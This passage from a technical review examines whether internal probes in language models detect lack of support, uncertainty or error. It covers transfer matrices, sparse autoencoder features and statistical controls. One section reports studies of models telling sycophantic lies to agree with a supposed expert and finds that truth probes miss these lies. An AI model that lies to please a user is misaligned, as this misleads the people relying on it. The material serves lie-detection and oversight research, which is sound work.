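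A well-founded forecast can also have high entropy. Suppose the prompt contains weather data that justify a 70% chance of rain. The model's distribution over rain and no rain has an entropy of 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two outcomes, yet the claim "there is a 70% chance of rain" has good support. One can fairly reply that the model is uncertain about the rain and not about the claim, but then the objection concerns only the model's confidence in the particular claim it makes, which the usual measures do not isolate. For example, a model asked for a prime number below 30 may name each of the ten with equal probability. Semantic entropy is then 2.30, although every answer is correct and the model may have excellent grounds for each.

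The narrow version of the objection holds only when the probe reads something like the model's own probability that the claim is true, and it would be odd to call that a confound. Token entropy and semantic entropy are different from that probability, and a probe that relies on them can fail where a probe for support would not.

Some evidence suggests that such signals are separate in models. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction a linear probe finds for accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind a model's verbally stated confidence. "Uncertainty" is therefore more than one internal signal, and a study that controls for one measure of it may not control for another.

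Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for separate signals of uncertainty and error. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers sorted multiple-choice answers by correctness and confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features were more active only when the model was uncertain, 255 only when it was wrong, and 102 in both cases. If error and uncertainty were the same thing inside the model, no features should be more active only when it was wrong.

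The features in that group, however, predicted correctness hardly better than chance, and only 7.5% of them stayed in the group when Patel and colleagues split confident from uncertain answers at the median. Three of the 102 mixed features reached an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.81 of output entropy. The objection is wrong as a definition, but in this model the information about error that was easiest to read out did come mixed with information about uncertainty.

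### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Under the shared-representation explanation, a model has something like a belief about whether a claim has support. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like.

- **Accuracy:** what a probe decodes from the state should be mostly right on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer.
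- **Coherence:** the decoded belief should stay the same under paraphrase, reverse under negation, and behave sensibly when "and" or "or" joins two claims.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding should work across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but decided against it, partly because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. Lack of support is closer to reasonableness than to truth, so it is hard to test for the same reason. They also warn that other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset, such as being "true and easily verifiable online". Obeso and colleagues used training labels that recorded something close to this property, since they counted a claim as hallucinated if a web search could not confirm it.

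Accuracy alone has misled researchers. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) re-examined the probes of Azaria and Mitchell, whose data contained no negated sentences. Adding negations to a set of common facts lowered the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent across sentences as "this is true".

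Transfer tests uniformity most directly, since the same weights have to work in both domains, but the result depends on the scoring. If the direction of truth is reversed in a new subject, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different way of decoding, whereas reporting the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, as Orgad and colleagues did, would count it as a success. Transfer is also some evidence of accuracy if the new labels are reliable. But a probe for uncertainty can pass both tests, because uncertainty may be encoded uniformly and may predict errors in many subjects.

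Testing for coherence requires paraphrases and negations of the same claim, which a new set of mathematics problems doesn't provide. Testing for use requires an intervention. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar distinction, due to Harding, between activations that carry information about a property and a system that uses this information for its task. A probe tests only whether the information is present, no matter how many domains it transfers to. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a test of use, researchers would push the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then ask the model what to take out in the rain and see whether it recommends a newspaper.

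## How far detectors transfer between datasets and error types

Researchers often measure transfer by training one probe on each of several datasets and testing every probe on all of them. The scores form a transfer matrix. Its diagonal shows how well each probe does on the kind of data it was trained on, and the other cells show transfer. Published results range from nearly perfect transfer to none, partly because a new dataset can differ in subject, question format, source of wrong answers or type of error, and often differs in several of these at once.

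### Results from 2024

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data improves transfer. They first trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama-2-7b-chat. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which covered three other kinds: factual questions, summarization and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with the difference in means. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

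The wrong answers in this study came from outside the model. Some were the wrong options of multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4-turbo wrote many of the others. A probe could therefore have learned, in part, to tell GPT-4-turbo's writing from the reference answers. This probably doesn't fully explain the results, because accuracy also reached 73% on Story Cloze, a set of short stories that comes with its own wrong endings.

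Orgad and colleagues used errors that the models had made themselves, on ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. They reported the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so no cell in their matrix for Mistral-7b-instruct could fall below 0.5. Most cells were above 0.5, but for this reason that is only weak evidence of widespread transfer.

Comparing the transferred probes with a simple baseline was more informative. The baseline was the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The transferred probes rarely beat this baseline. When they did, the training and test tasks usually needed similar skills, such as recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles) or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models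 encode several distinct notions of truth.

They could not explain one exception, which is similar to the case of invented entities and mathematics. The probe trained on TriviaQA transferred well to mathematics, but not the reverse. Obeso and colleagues also included trivia questions in their training mix, so whatever caused this asymmetry may have contributed to their result.

### Failures in 2025

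Results from the next year were more pessimistic. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets and compared their scores and weights. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the labels again recorded whether its own answer was right. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on each other's data, but probes for biology questions and for mathematics transferred poorly.

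Azizian and colleagues compared probes using the cosine between their weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and the paper called them near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the word, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional hidden space would typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so 0.3 would be a large overlap by comparison. The cosine was also only a moderate guide to transfer, accounting for 35% of the variation in how much AUC a probe lost on a new task.

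Training on the six other datasets did not close the gap, and neither did a more elaborate detector that combined 16 small neural networks. Azizian and colleagues also wanted a cut-off that would let no more than 30% of wrong answers on a new task pass as correct. With the default cut-off, 34% passed on average, and the rate varied widely between tasks. A much stricter method reduced the rate to 9%, but then only 24% of correct answers passed.

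Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied responses that contradict or go beyond a supplied document. Their main dataset was RAGTruth, which contains summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions written from structured data, and they also used a smaller dataset called Dolly. The detector they moved between the two, ReDeEP, combines a measure of the model's attention to the document with a measure of how much the MLPs change its computation. It is not a trained probe, but its settings have to be tuned on labelled data.

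With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored an AUC of 0.50 on Dolly when its settings were tuned on RAGTruth, and 0.62 when they were tuned on Dolly itself. On RAGTruth, it scored 0.72 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.75 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Transfer seems to have failed only from RAGTruth to Dolly.

However, a detector could score about 0.72 just by recognizing the kind of task. In RAGTruth, this model's answers contained hallucinations in 88% of the data descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 22% of the summaries. With 150 answers of each kind, a rule that flags every data description and nothing else would flag 132 of the 243 answers with hallucinations and 18 of the 207 without, which gives an AUC of (1 + 0.54 − 0.09)/2 = 0.73. Dubanowska and colleagues tried such a rule on another model, Llama-2-7B, and it scored 0.71, close to ReDeEP's 0.73 to 0.75. Within single kinds of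 task, ReDeEP's AUC for Llama-3-8B was only 0.51 to 0.60.

Trained probes had the same weakness. On Llama-2-7B, logistic regression scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole and between 0.64 and 0.69 within each kind of task. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it scored 0.51. A probe could recognise the data descriptions perfectly because their prompts had a distinctive format. Recognising them helps a probe fit the pooled training data but doesn't help at all on SQuAD. The failure may therefore reflect a confound in the training data more than any difference in how the model encodes errors.

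### Code, mathematics and documents in 2026

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, published a full matrix for six domains, including code. Their classifiers read individual neurons inside the MLPs instead of hidden states, and the method of training selects a small number of neurons for each domain. The labels recorded whether the model answered a benchmark question correctly. In the code domain, the question was whether a piece of code had a security flaw. These are the average AUCs over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

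| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

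The classifiers average 0.783 when tested on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that hallucination has no universal signature in the model. Their results for code cannot support that, because even the classifiers trained on code scored only 0.585 on it. With so little signal in code itself, poor transfer to or from it was almost inevitable.

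The best transfer was between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, so the shared format could be the reason. The evidence for separate sets of neurons is also weaker than it seems, because retraining a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed changed many of the selected neurons. The overlap between the two selections (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) averaged only 0.47.

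Some cells were far below chance, down to 0.21 for a classifier trained on code and tested on moral questions. But the test sets had only 26 to 264 items. For 26 items, half of them wrong, the Hanley and McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 at chance level, so single cells are less reliable than the averages.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on a model's solutions to MATH problems scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Even probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself scored only 0.63 to 0.69. The poor transfer from MATH does not contradict the result of Obeso and colleagues, who tested transfer to mathematics, because transfer can be better in one direction than the other.

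*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. Probes trained on simple facts transferred well to other statements that the model could check by recalling facts, but much less well to most statements that required counting. Performance on arithmetic also fell rapidly once an expression had more than one operation. This may be because a model reading a finished statement can't write out the steps, so its hidden states may not yet contain the answer. A model that writes out its solution, as in the MATH test of Obeso and colleagues, has much more opportunity to compute the answer.

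Detectors can score much lower on a new dataset even when the type of error stays the same. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) examined errors in tool calls, the structured commands with which a model operates other software. Probes for one type of error, a wrong value in the command, scored above 0.9 when trained and tested on the Glaive dataset. When probes were trained on either Glaive or a second dataset, BFCL, and tested on the other, scores peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75. A similar drop in a test of a new error type may therefore have little to do with the error type.

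To detect errors about documents, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran a second model on the document, the question and the finished answer in *Grounding Probes*. They trained a linear probe on that model's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens, using 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth. The probe scored 0.88 to 0.89 on new RAGTruth answers, depending on the second model used. Within each type of task, it scored 0.86 to 0.88 on data descriptions, 0.86 to 0.87 on answers to questions and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries, so it was not just recognising data descriptions.

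Six models wrote the RAGTruth answers. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the probe's AUC by only about 0.02, so the probe transferred well to answers from a new model, though not to a new type of error. A probe on a second model has no access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer, but it could still detect how improbable the text is under the second model.

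None of these studies compares mathematics, code and document-based errors in one transfer matrix. When the subject or the error type changes, the dataset usually changes too, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributes to a drop in performance.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues controlled their data more tightly. They collected true and false statements of five types:

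- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** judgments about whether a described action is wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, half of them false. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset. The false versions used several kinds of change, such as a negation or a wrong number, to make it harder for a probe to rely on wording.

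They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert, they counted this as a lie. The honest comparison used the same question and expert, but the expert preferred the model's original answer.

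For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled false statements as honest, because the user had asked for dishonesty, and true statements as lies.

In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five types also worked well on the others; for example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types, which is worse than chance.

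The two representations may still have something in common despite the AUC of 0.28, because reversing the probe's scores would raise it to 0.72. In the expectation-inverted data, "lie" means a true statement, so a probe that had learned to recognise literal truth would get the five types backwards. Transfer in the other direction was near chance rather than clearly below it, so the instruction to pretend probably also changes how the model represents the statements.

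Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe that gave the best transfer among the five types, so the contrast with lying is somewhat sharper than it might be with another layer or probe. The statements were also written for the experiment, so a probe that separates them may not catch the mistakes a model makes when it answers freely.

Transfer also depends on whether the model has been trained as a chat assistant. In the 70B model, probes trained on four of the types (all except ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before this training and 0.62 after it.

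### Why some pairs of probes transfer

To explain these results, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions with a measure that takes account of how the hidden states vary. Suppose probes A and B have weights wA and wB. They give a hidden state h the scores wA·h and wB·h. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Across the test data, the variance of A's scores is wA′ΣwA, that of B's is wB′ΣwB, and the covariance of the two is wA′ΣwB. (The prime turns a column of numbers into a row.) Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives

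cos_Σ = wA′ΣwB / √((wA′ΣwA)(wB′ΣwB))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which Ying and colleagues call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. If every dimension varied equally and independently, Σ would cancel out and leave the plain cosine. But in their data, most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. The weights in the other dimensions count fully in the plain cosine but hardly affect the scores.

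An invented two-dimensional example shows the difference. The two coordinates are independent, with variances of 4 and 0.01. Probe A has weights (1, 5), probe B has (1, −5), and probe C has (0, 1).

| Pair | Plain cosine | Covariance-weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.92 | 0.88 |
| A and C | 0.98 | 0.24 |

The plain cosine between A and B is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. The weighted cosine is (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25) = 0.88. The second coordinate barely changes, so the scores of A and B mostly reflect the first, and the two probes rank hidden states in nearly the same order. A and C point in almost the same direction, but C uses only the second coordinate, which contributes very little to A's scores.

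The link to AUC is exact in a simple case. Suppose that right and wrong answers in the test data are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, and that their averages differ by δ. The best linear probe then has weights with ΣwB = δ. If B is that probe, the gap between the average scores that A gives to wrong and right answers is wA·δ = wA′ΣwB. Dividing this by the standard deviation of A's scores gives

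d_A = cos_Σ × d_B

where d is each probe's gap in standard deviations, and the AUC is Φ(d/√2). Suppose the best probe has an AUC of 0.95. If that probe is B, probe A will score 0.93 on the same data. If it is C, probe A will score only 0.66. (In this derivation, Σ is the covariance within each class. Ying and colleagues used the covariance of all the test data, which changes the numbers but not the principle.)

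In their experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUC (R² = 0.98), and the plain cosine for 56%. In simulations with five kinds of distribution, the weighted version always accounted for at least 95%. The 98% is less surprising when the probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, because its scores can then almost stand in for the labels, and a high correlation with them more or less amounts to a high AUC. The weighted cosine requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, so it is more useful for explaining transfer afterwards than for predicting it.

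The similarity score cannot show what two probes share, because its formula contains only weights and covariances. In the example, the first coordinate could stand for lack of support, uncertainty, or the length of the answer, and the similarity of A and B would still be 0.88.

### Poor transfer does not rule out a common direction

A probe trained on one dataset may miss a general direction because other patterns separate that dataset's examples more easily. Ying and colleagues' joint probe even worked on both kinds of lying, but its direction may be a sum of several narrower directions.

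Azizian and colleagues added up the weights of seven separately trained probes, and the sum did about as well as a probe trained on all seven datasets together. If the probes' directions hardly interfere with one another, each part of the sum can handle its own dataset. A probe can therefore succeed on every domain included in its training without any general direction.

Testing on a dataset left out of training avoids this problem. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Probes trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth scored between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. Patterns specific to one training dataset would not have helped on the fourth, so these probes had picked up something that carries over between datasets, which the probes trained only on TruthfulQA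 had not learned.

This seems to conflict with the study by Azizian and colleagues, in which mixed training failed. The results may differ because *The Confidence Manifold* used ready-made right and wrong answers to fairly similar kinds of questions, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers and included mathematics.

Transfer also depends on how researchers label the training data. Bhandari and colleagues compared their balanced "True" and "False" labels with ordinary labels of right and wrong. The ordinary labels gave better results for two of the three models on TriviaQA, where all the probes were trained, but the balanced labels gave better results in five of six comparisons on new datasets. For Gemma-2-2b, the balanced labels raised the AUC on HaluEval from 0.65 to 0.74 and on PopQA from 0.54 to 0.65. The ordinary probe's result on PopQA could have been mistaken for evidence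 that the model has no common signal, yet a different probe on the same model found a moderate one. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

### Good transfer does not reveal what the direction encodes

Some explanations for successful transfer, such as reliance on wording, are easy to check. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a "transfer floor", the score of a classifier that sees only the wording and is trained and tested on the same data as the probe. In one of Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests, probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99, while the floor was 0.50, so wording alone does not explain their success. The floor cannot rule out that the probes rely on a property that exists only inside the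 model, such as uncertainty.

Detectors can transfer even when they are applied before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states taken after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted which answers would be correct on several other sets of factual questions, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes' scores were also strongly related to whether a model replied "I don't know".

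The direction these probes found generalizes across the factual datasets, but it could represent how likely the model is to answer that kind of question correctly rather than whether a particular claim has support. A probe that reads the answer itself could transfer for the same reason, since later hidden states may still contain that information. The trivia questions in Obeso and colleagues' training mix were ones the model always got right or always got wrong, so training on them would have encouraged a probe to use this information.

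## Uncertainty as the common signal

A probe trained on invented names could flag wrong mathematics just by detecting the model's uncertainty. The model would have to be less certain when it is wrong in either domain, and its hidden states would have to encode uncertainty similarly in both. The results of Obeso and colleagues are consistent with the first condition, since semantic entropy matched the linear probe on MATH for the smaller Llama model.

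Older work supports the second condition. Kossen and colleagues tested how well two kinds of probe found wrong answers on tasks absent from training. One kind was trained to predict semantic entropy and the other to predict whether an answer was right. The entropy probes did better, although they were trained without correctness labels. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict from hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on the world.

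Uncertainty cannot explain every success. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, probes trained on correctness separated right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on stand-ins for entropy did not. On ordinary question sets, the correctness probes did only as well as measures taken from the model's output. Uncertainty can therefore explain less of a detector's success when more of the errors are confident.

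### Holding uncertainty constant

The most direct control is to compare only answers with similar entropy. A researcher sorts the answers by entropy, cuts the list into bands, and computes the AUC from pairs of one wrong and one right answer in the same band. This takes a lot of data, because the low-entropy bands contain few wrong answers. With 500 MATH solutions in ten equal bands, one band might have 5 wrong and 45 right solutions, and an AUC of 0.70 in that band would have a standard error of about 0.14.

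Another approach is to let the model attempt the same problem several times and compare its right attempts with its wrong ones. The problem's difficulty and subject are then the same for both. Semantic entropy is also the same, because it describes the spread of answers to a question and has a single value for all attempts at it. The comparison therefore controls for semantic entropy exactly, without measuring it. Token entropy can still differ between attempts, so it needs a separate check.

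Some studies test only on confident errors, usually wrong answers that the model repeats when asked again. The right answers in these tests should be equally confident. Otherwise the detector may still be ranking answers by uncertainty, treating either the more certain or the less certain ones as errors.

Regression uses all the data. The researcher predicts both the detector's score and the error label from measured uncertainty, subtracts the predictions, and checks whether the remainders still correlate. This partial correlation is convenient, but it tends to remove too little of uncertainty's effect.

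### Why controlling for measured uncertainty removes too little

Suppose a detector reads only the model's true uncertainty, which correlates at 0.5 with error. The researcher can measure that uncertainty only imperfectly, for example from a handful of sampled answers. Suppose the measure's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true uncertainty, is also 0.5. The measure then correlates at √0.5 = 0.71 with true uncertainty, and so with the detector, and at 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.35 with error.

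With D for the detector's score, E for error and M for measured uncertainty, the partial correlation is

r(D, E given M) = (r_DE − r_DM × r_EM) / √((1 − r_DM²)(1 − r_EM²))

The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.71 × 0.35) / √(0.5 × 0.875) = 0.25 / 0.66 = 0.38. About three quarters of the original correlation of 0.5 therefore remains, even though the detector uses only uncertainty.

Narrow bands do not solve this, because answers with the same measured uncertainty still differ in their true uncertainty. If right and wrong answers are equally common and true uncertainty is normally distributed in each group, this detector has an AUC of 0.79 over all answers. Within very narrow bands of measured uncertainty, it still scores 0.73:

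| Reliability of the measure | Partial correlation left | AUC left within narrow bands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Researchers can estimate the reliability by correlating the entropies from two separate sets of samples across questions. If two sets of five correlate at 0.5, five samples have a reliability of 0.5. The Spearman–Brown formula, kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), predicts the reliability after multiplying the number of samples by k, where ρ is the original reliability. For 20 samples, k is 4 and the predicted reliability is 0.8. In the example above, the detector correlates at 0.71 with the measure. Dividing by √0.5 to correct for the noise gives 1, so the detector's score carries the same information as true uncertainty.

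More samples only reduce sampling noise, however, and don't help if the detector measures a different kind of uncertainty. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) shows how often this could matter. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that a model answered with a hallucination, so semantic entropy was zero. On six of seven datasets, token probabilities still typically indicated more uncertainty for hallucinations than for other answers with zero semantic entropy.

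Noise can also lower the correlation between a probe and an uncertainty measure, so a modest correlation is weak evidence that they detect different things. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with linear probes for correctness on TriviaQA. Across four models, the two scores correlated at only 0.34 to 0.54. With Gemma 3 4B, both had an AUC of 0.752 and the correlation was 0.34, so they often ranked answers differently. But even two measures of the same quantity would correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 if each had a reliability of 0.5.

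Phillips and colleagues also found that probe scores varied widely among answers with zero semantic entropy, and that the wrong answers often got higher risk scores. This is better evidence for a separate signal, though token-level uncertainty could again explain some of it. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on the same dataset.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the confidence that models state in words with the probability they give to their chosen option. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.65. After Kumaran regressed out the option probabilities, the median AUC was 0.49, about chance. An imperfect control would have left some of the association in place, so stated confidence probably contained little information about correctness beyond the probabilities.

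The reverse regression is harder to interpret. With stated confidence regressed out, the option probabilities still predicted correctness with a median AUC of 0.69. But stated confidence is a poor measure of uncertainty, so regressing it out would leave much of the uncertainty in the probabilities.

Kumaran also trained linear probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer. A probe for correctness reached about 0.66, roughly the same as the confidence measures combined. A probe for whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer reached 0.94. An error detector may therefore also be detecting whether the model will keep its answer.

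Regression can also remove too much, for the same reason as erasure: a model is often uncertain because it lacks support for a claim.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model answered logic puzzles that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A linear probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758. Kirin used only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. Token confidence, the probability of the tokens the model chose, had an AUC of 0.515.

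A probe can beat a measure of uncertainty by recognising hard questions, so these figures alone do not show that it detects much more than uncertainty. Kirin then tried 1,164 further questions with longer proofs and added simple features of the question to the baseline. Token confidence and these features together predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states raised the AUC by about 0.05, which was too little to distinguish from chance in this test.

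Comparing attempts at the same puzzle removes that possibility. In 73 pairs not used for training, the probe scored the right attempt higher than the wrong one 74% of the time. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is about five percentage points, so 74% is clearly above chance. But a language model fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information is visible in the text. The same test on grade-school mathematics was inconclusive, partly because the model got nearly all of those problems right.

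In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) directly compared probes with confidence on code. Most of their models were diffusion language models, which start from a partly masked text and revise it over several steps. They counted an attempt as right if the program passed its unit tests. They computed the AUC for each programming problem from the right and wrong attempts at it, then averaged over problems.

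With DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 0.842 and token entropy 0.838. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional model that writes one token after another, the probe scored 0.677 and the probability of the whole program 0.703. The samples were small, with 19 problems for DiffuCoder and 56 for Qwen. The probes' scores are also slightly inflated, because Miglani and colleagues picked the best layer using the same scores they reported. The results resemble the tie on MATH with the smaller Llama model, but here differences in difficulty between problems can't explain them.

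Miglani and colleagues also made small edits to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". Some edited programs still passed the tests and others failed. DiffuCoder's probe separated the passing programs from the failing ones with an AUC of 0.670 on one set of problems and 0.692 on another, even though the two groups were matched by kind of edit. Broad differences in style therefore do not explain the probe's success. Uncertainty might still explain it, because an edit that breaks a program may also make the code less probable.

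### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Patel and colleagues looked for separate signals of uncertainty and error. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B exam questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and computed the entropy over the four options directly from each model's probabilities, which avoids sampling noise. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half. They then split each quarter by whether the model answered correctly, which gave four groups.

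They then compared the activity of sparse autoencoder features between the groups. They compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers to find features linked to uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident right answers to find features linked to error. Features that passed only one test counted as "pure", and those that passed both counted as mixed (Patel and colleagues call them "confounded"). Neither comparison used the uncertain wrong answers, so they would have missed a feature active only for those.

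To see what a feature does, they set its activity to zero and let the model finish its computation. They tested at most five features per layer from each group. For Llama, the results were:

| Features | Number found | Effect of suppressing them | Share still in the group with a median split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | One feature alone lowers accuracy by 10.2 points | 38.7% |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | Average change in accuracy of −0.03 points | 7.5% |
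| Mixed | 102 | 55 selected features together raise accuracy by 1.1 points | 90.2% |

Of the 137 pure incorrectness features tested, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy when suppressed. This group also predicted errors hardly better than chance, whereas a classifier using three mixed features from layer 18 almost matched output entropy (AUC 0.787 against 0.805). If the model answered only when this classifier gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, its accuracy would rise from 62% to 81%, and it would answer 53% of the questions.

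Patel and colleagues selected mixed features that each lowered entropy without lowering accuracy when suppressed individually. Suppressing 55 of these together on questions not used for the selection cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, or about 77 more right answers out of 7,021. Suppressing random features chosen by the same procedure changed almost nothing, so the effect is specific to the mixed group. Because the model became far more confident but only slightly more accurate, the mixed features behave in this respect more like signals of uncertainty than signals of error.

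When the researchers selected features only for lowering entropy, suppressing the resulting 86 features cut accuracy by almost 11 points, so some of the mixed features evidently contribute to correct answers. The 55 selected features also worked on two other multiple-choice datasets without a new selection, raising accuracy by 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.7 on RACE. The gains in Gemma were smaller, at 0.2 points on MMLU.

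The evidence for a separate group of incorrectness features is weak. Patel and colleagues used a significance threshold of p < 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. For every 1,000 features with no real connection to error, about 25 to 50 would pass by chance, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. These features would predict nothing, and suppressing them would have no effect, which is much like what the study found.

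When the researchers split the answers at the median entropy, most of the incorrectness features moved into the mixed group rather than disappearing, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. This suggests that the model largely encodes error and uncertainty together, and that a pure group appears mainly when the comparison leaves out answers with mid-range entropy.

The study covers only multiple-choice questions and two models of similar size, and other sparse autoencoders might divide the hidden states differently. A linear probe can combine many weak directions that no single feature captures. A classifier that used both the three mixed features and output entropy would show whether the features improve on entropy alone.

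### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports a nearly direct test of what transfers. Ten open-weight models learned to predict their own accuracy, and the researchers then checked what the predictions tracked on new topics and datasets.

They used multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, with no written reasoning. Accuracy on a question was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Output consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were:

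consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. Confident errors score low on accuracy but high on consistency. For example, if a model gives 0.97 to one wrong option out of four and 0.01 to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. Like the entropy in Patel and colleagues' study, both values come directly from the model's probabilities, so they have no sampling noise.

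Yax and colleagues adapted each model with LoRA and trained a linear probe on top to predict accuracy before the model answered. The training data left out whole topics, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by a single digit. On these topics, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on average. When the models stated their confidence in words without this training, the correlation was 0.04.

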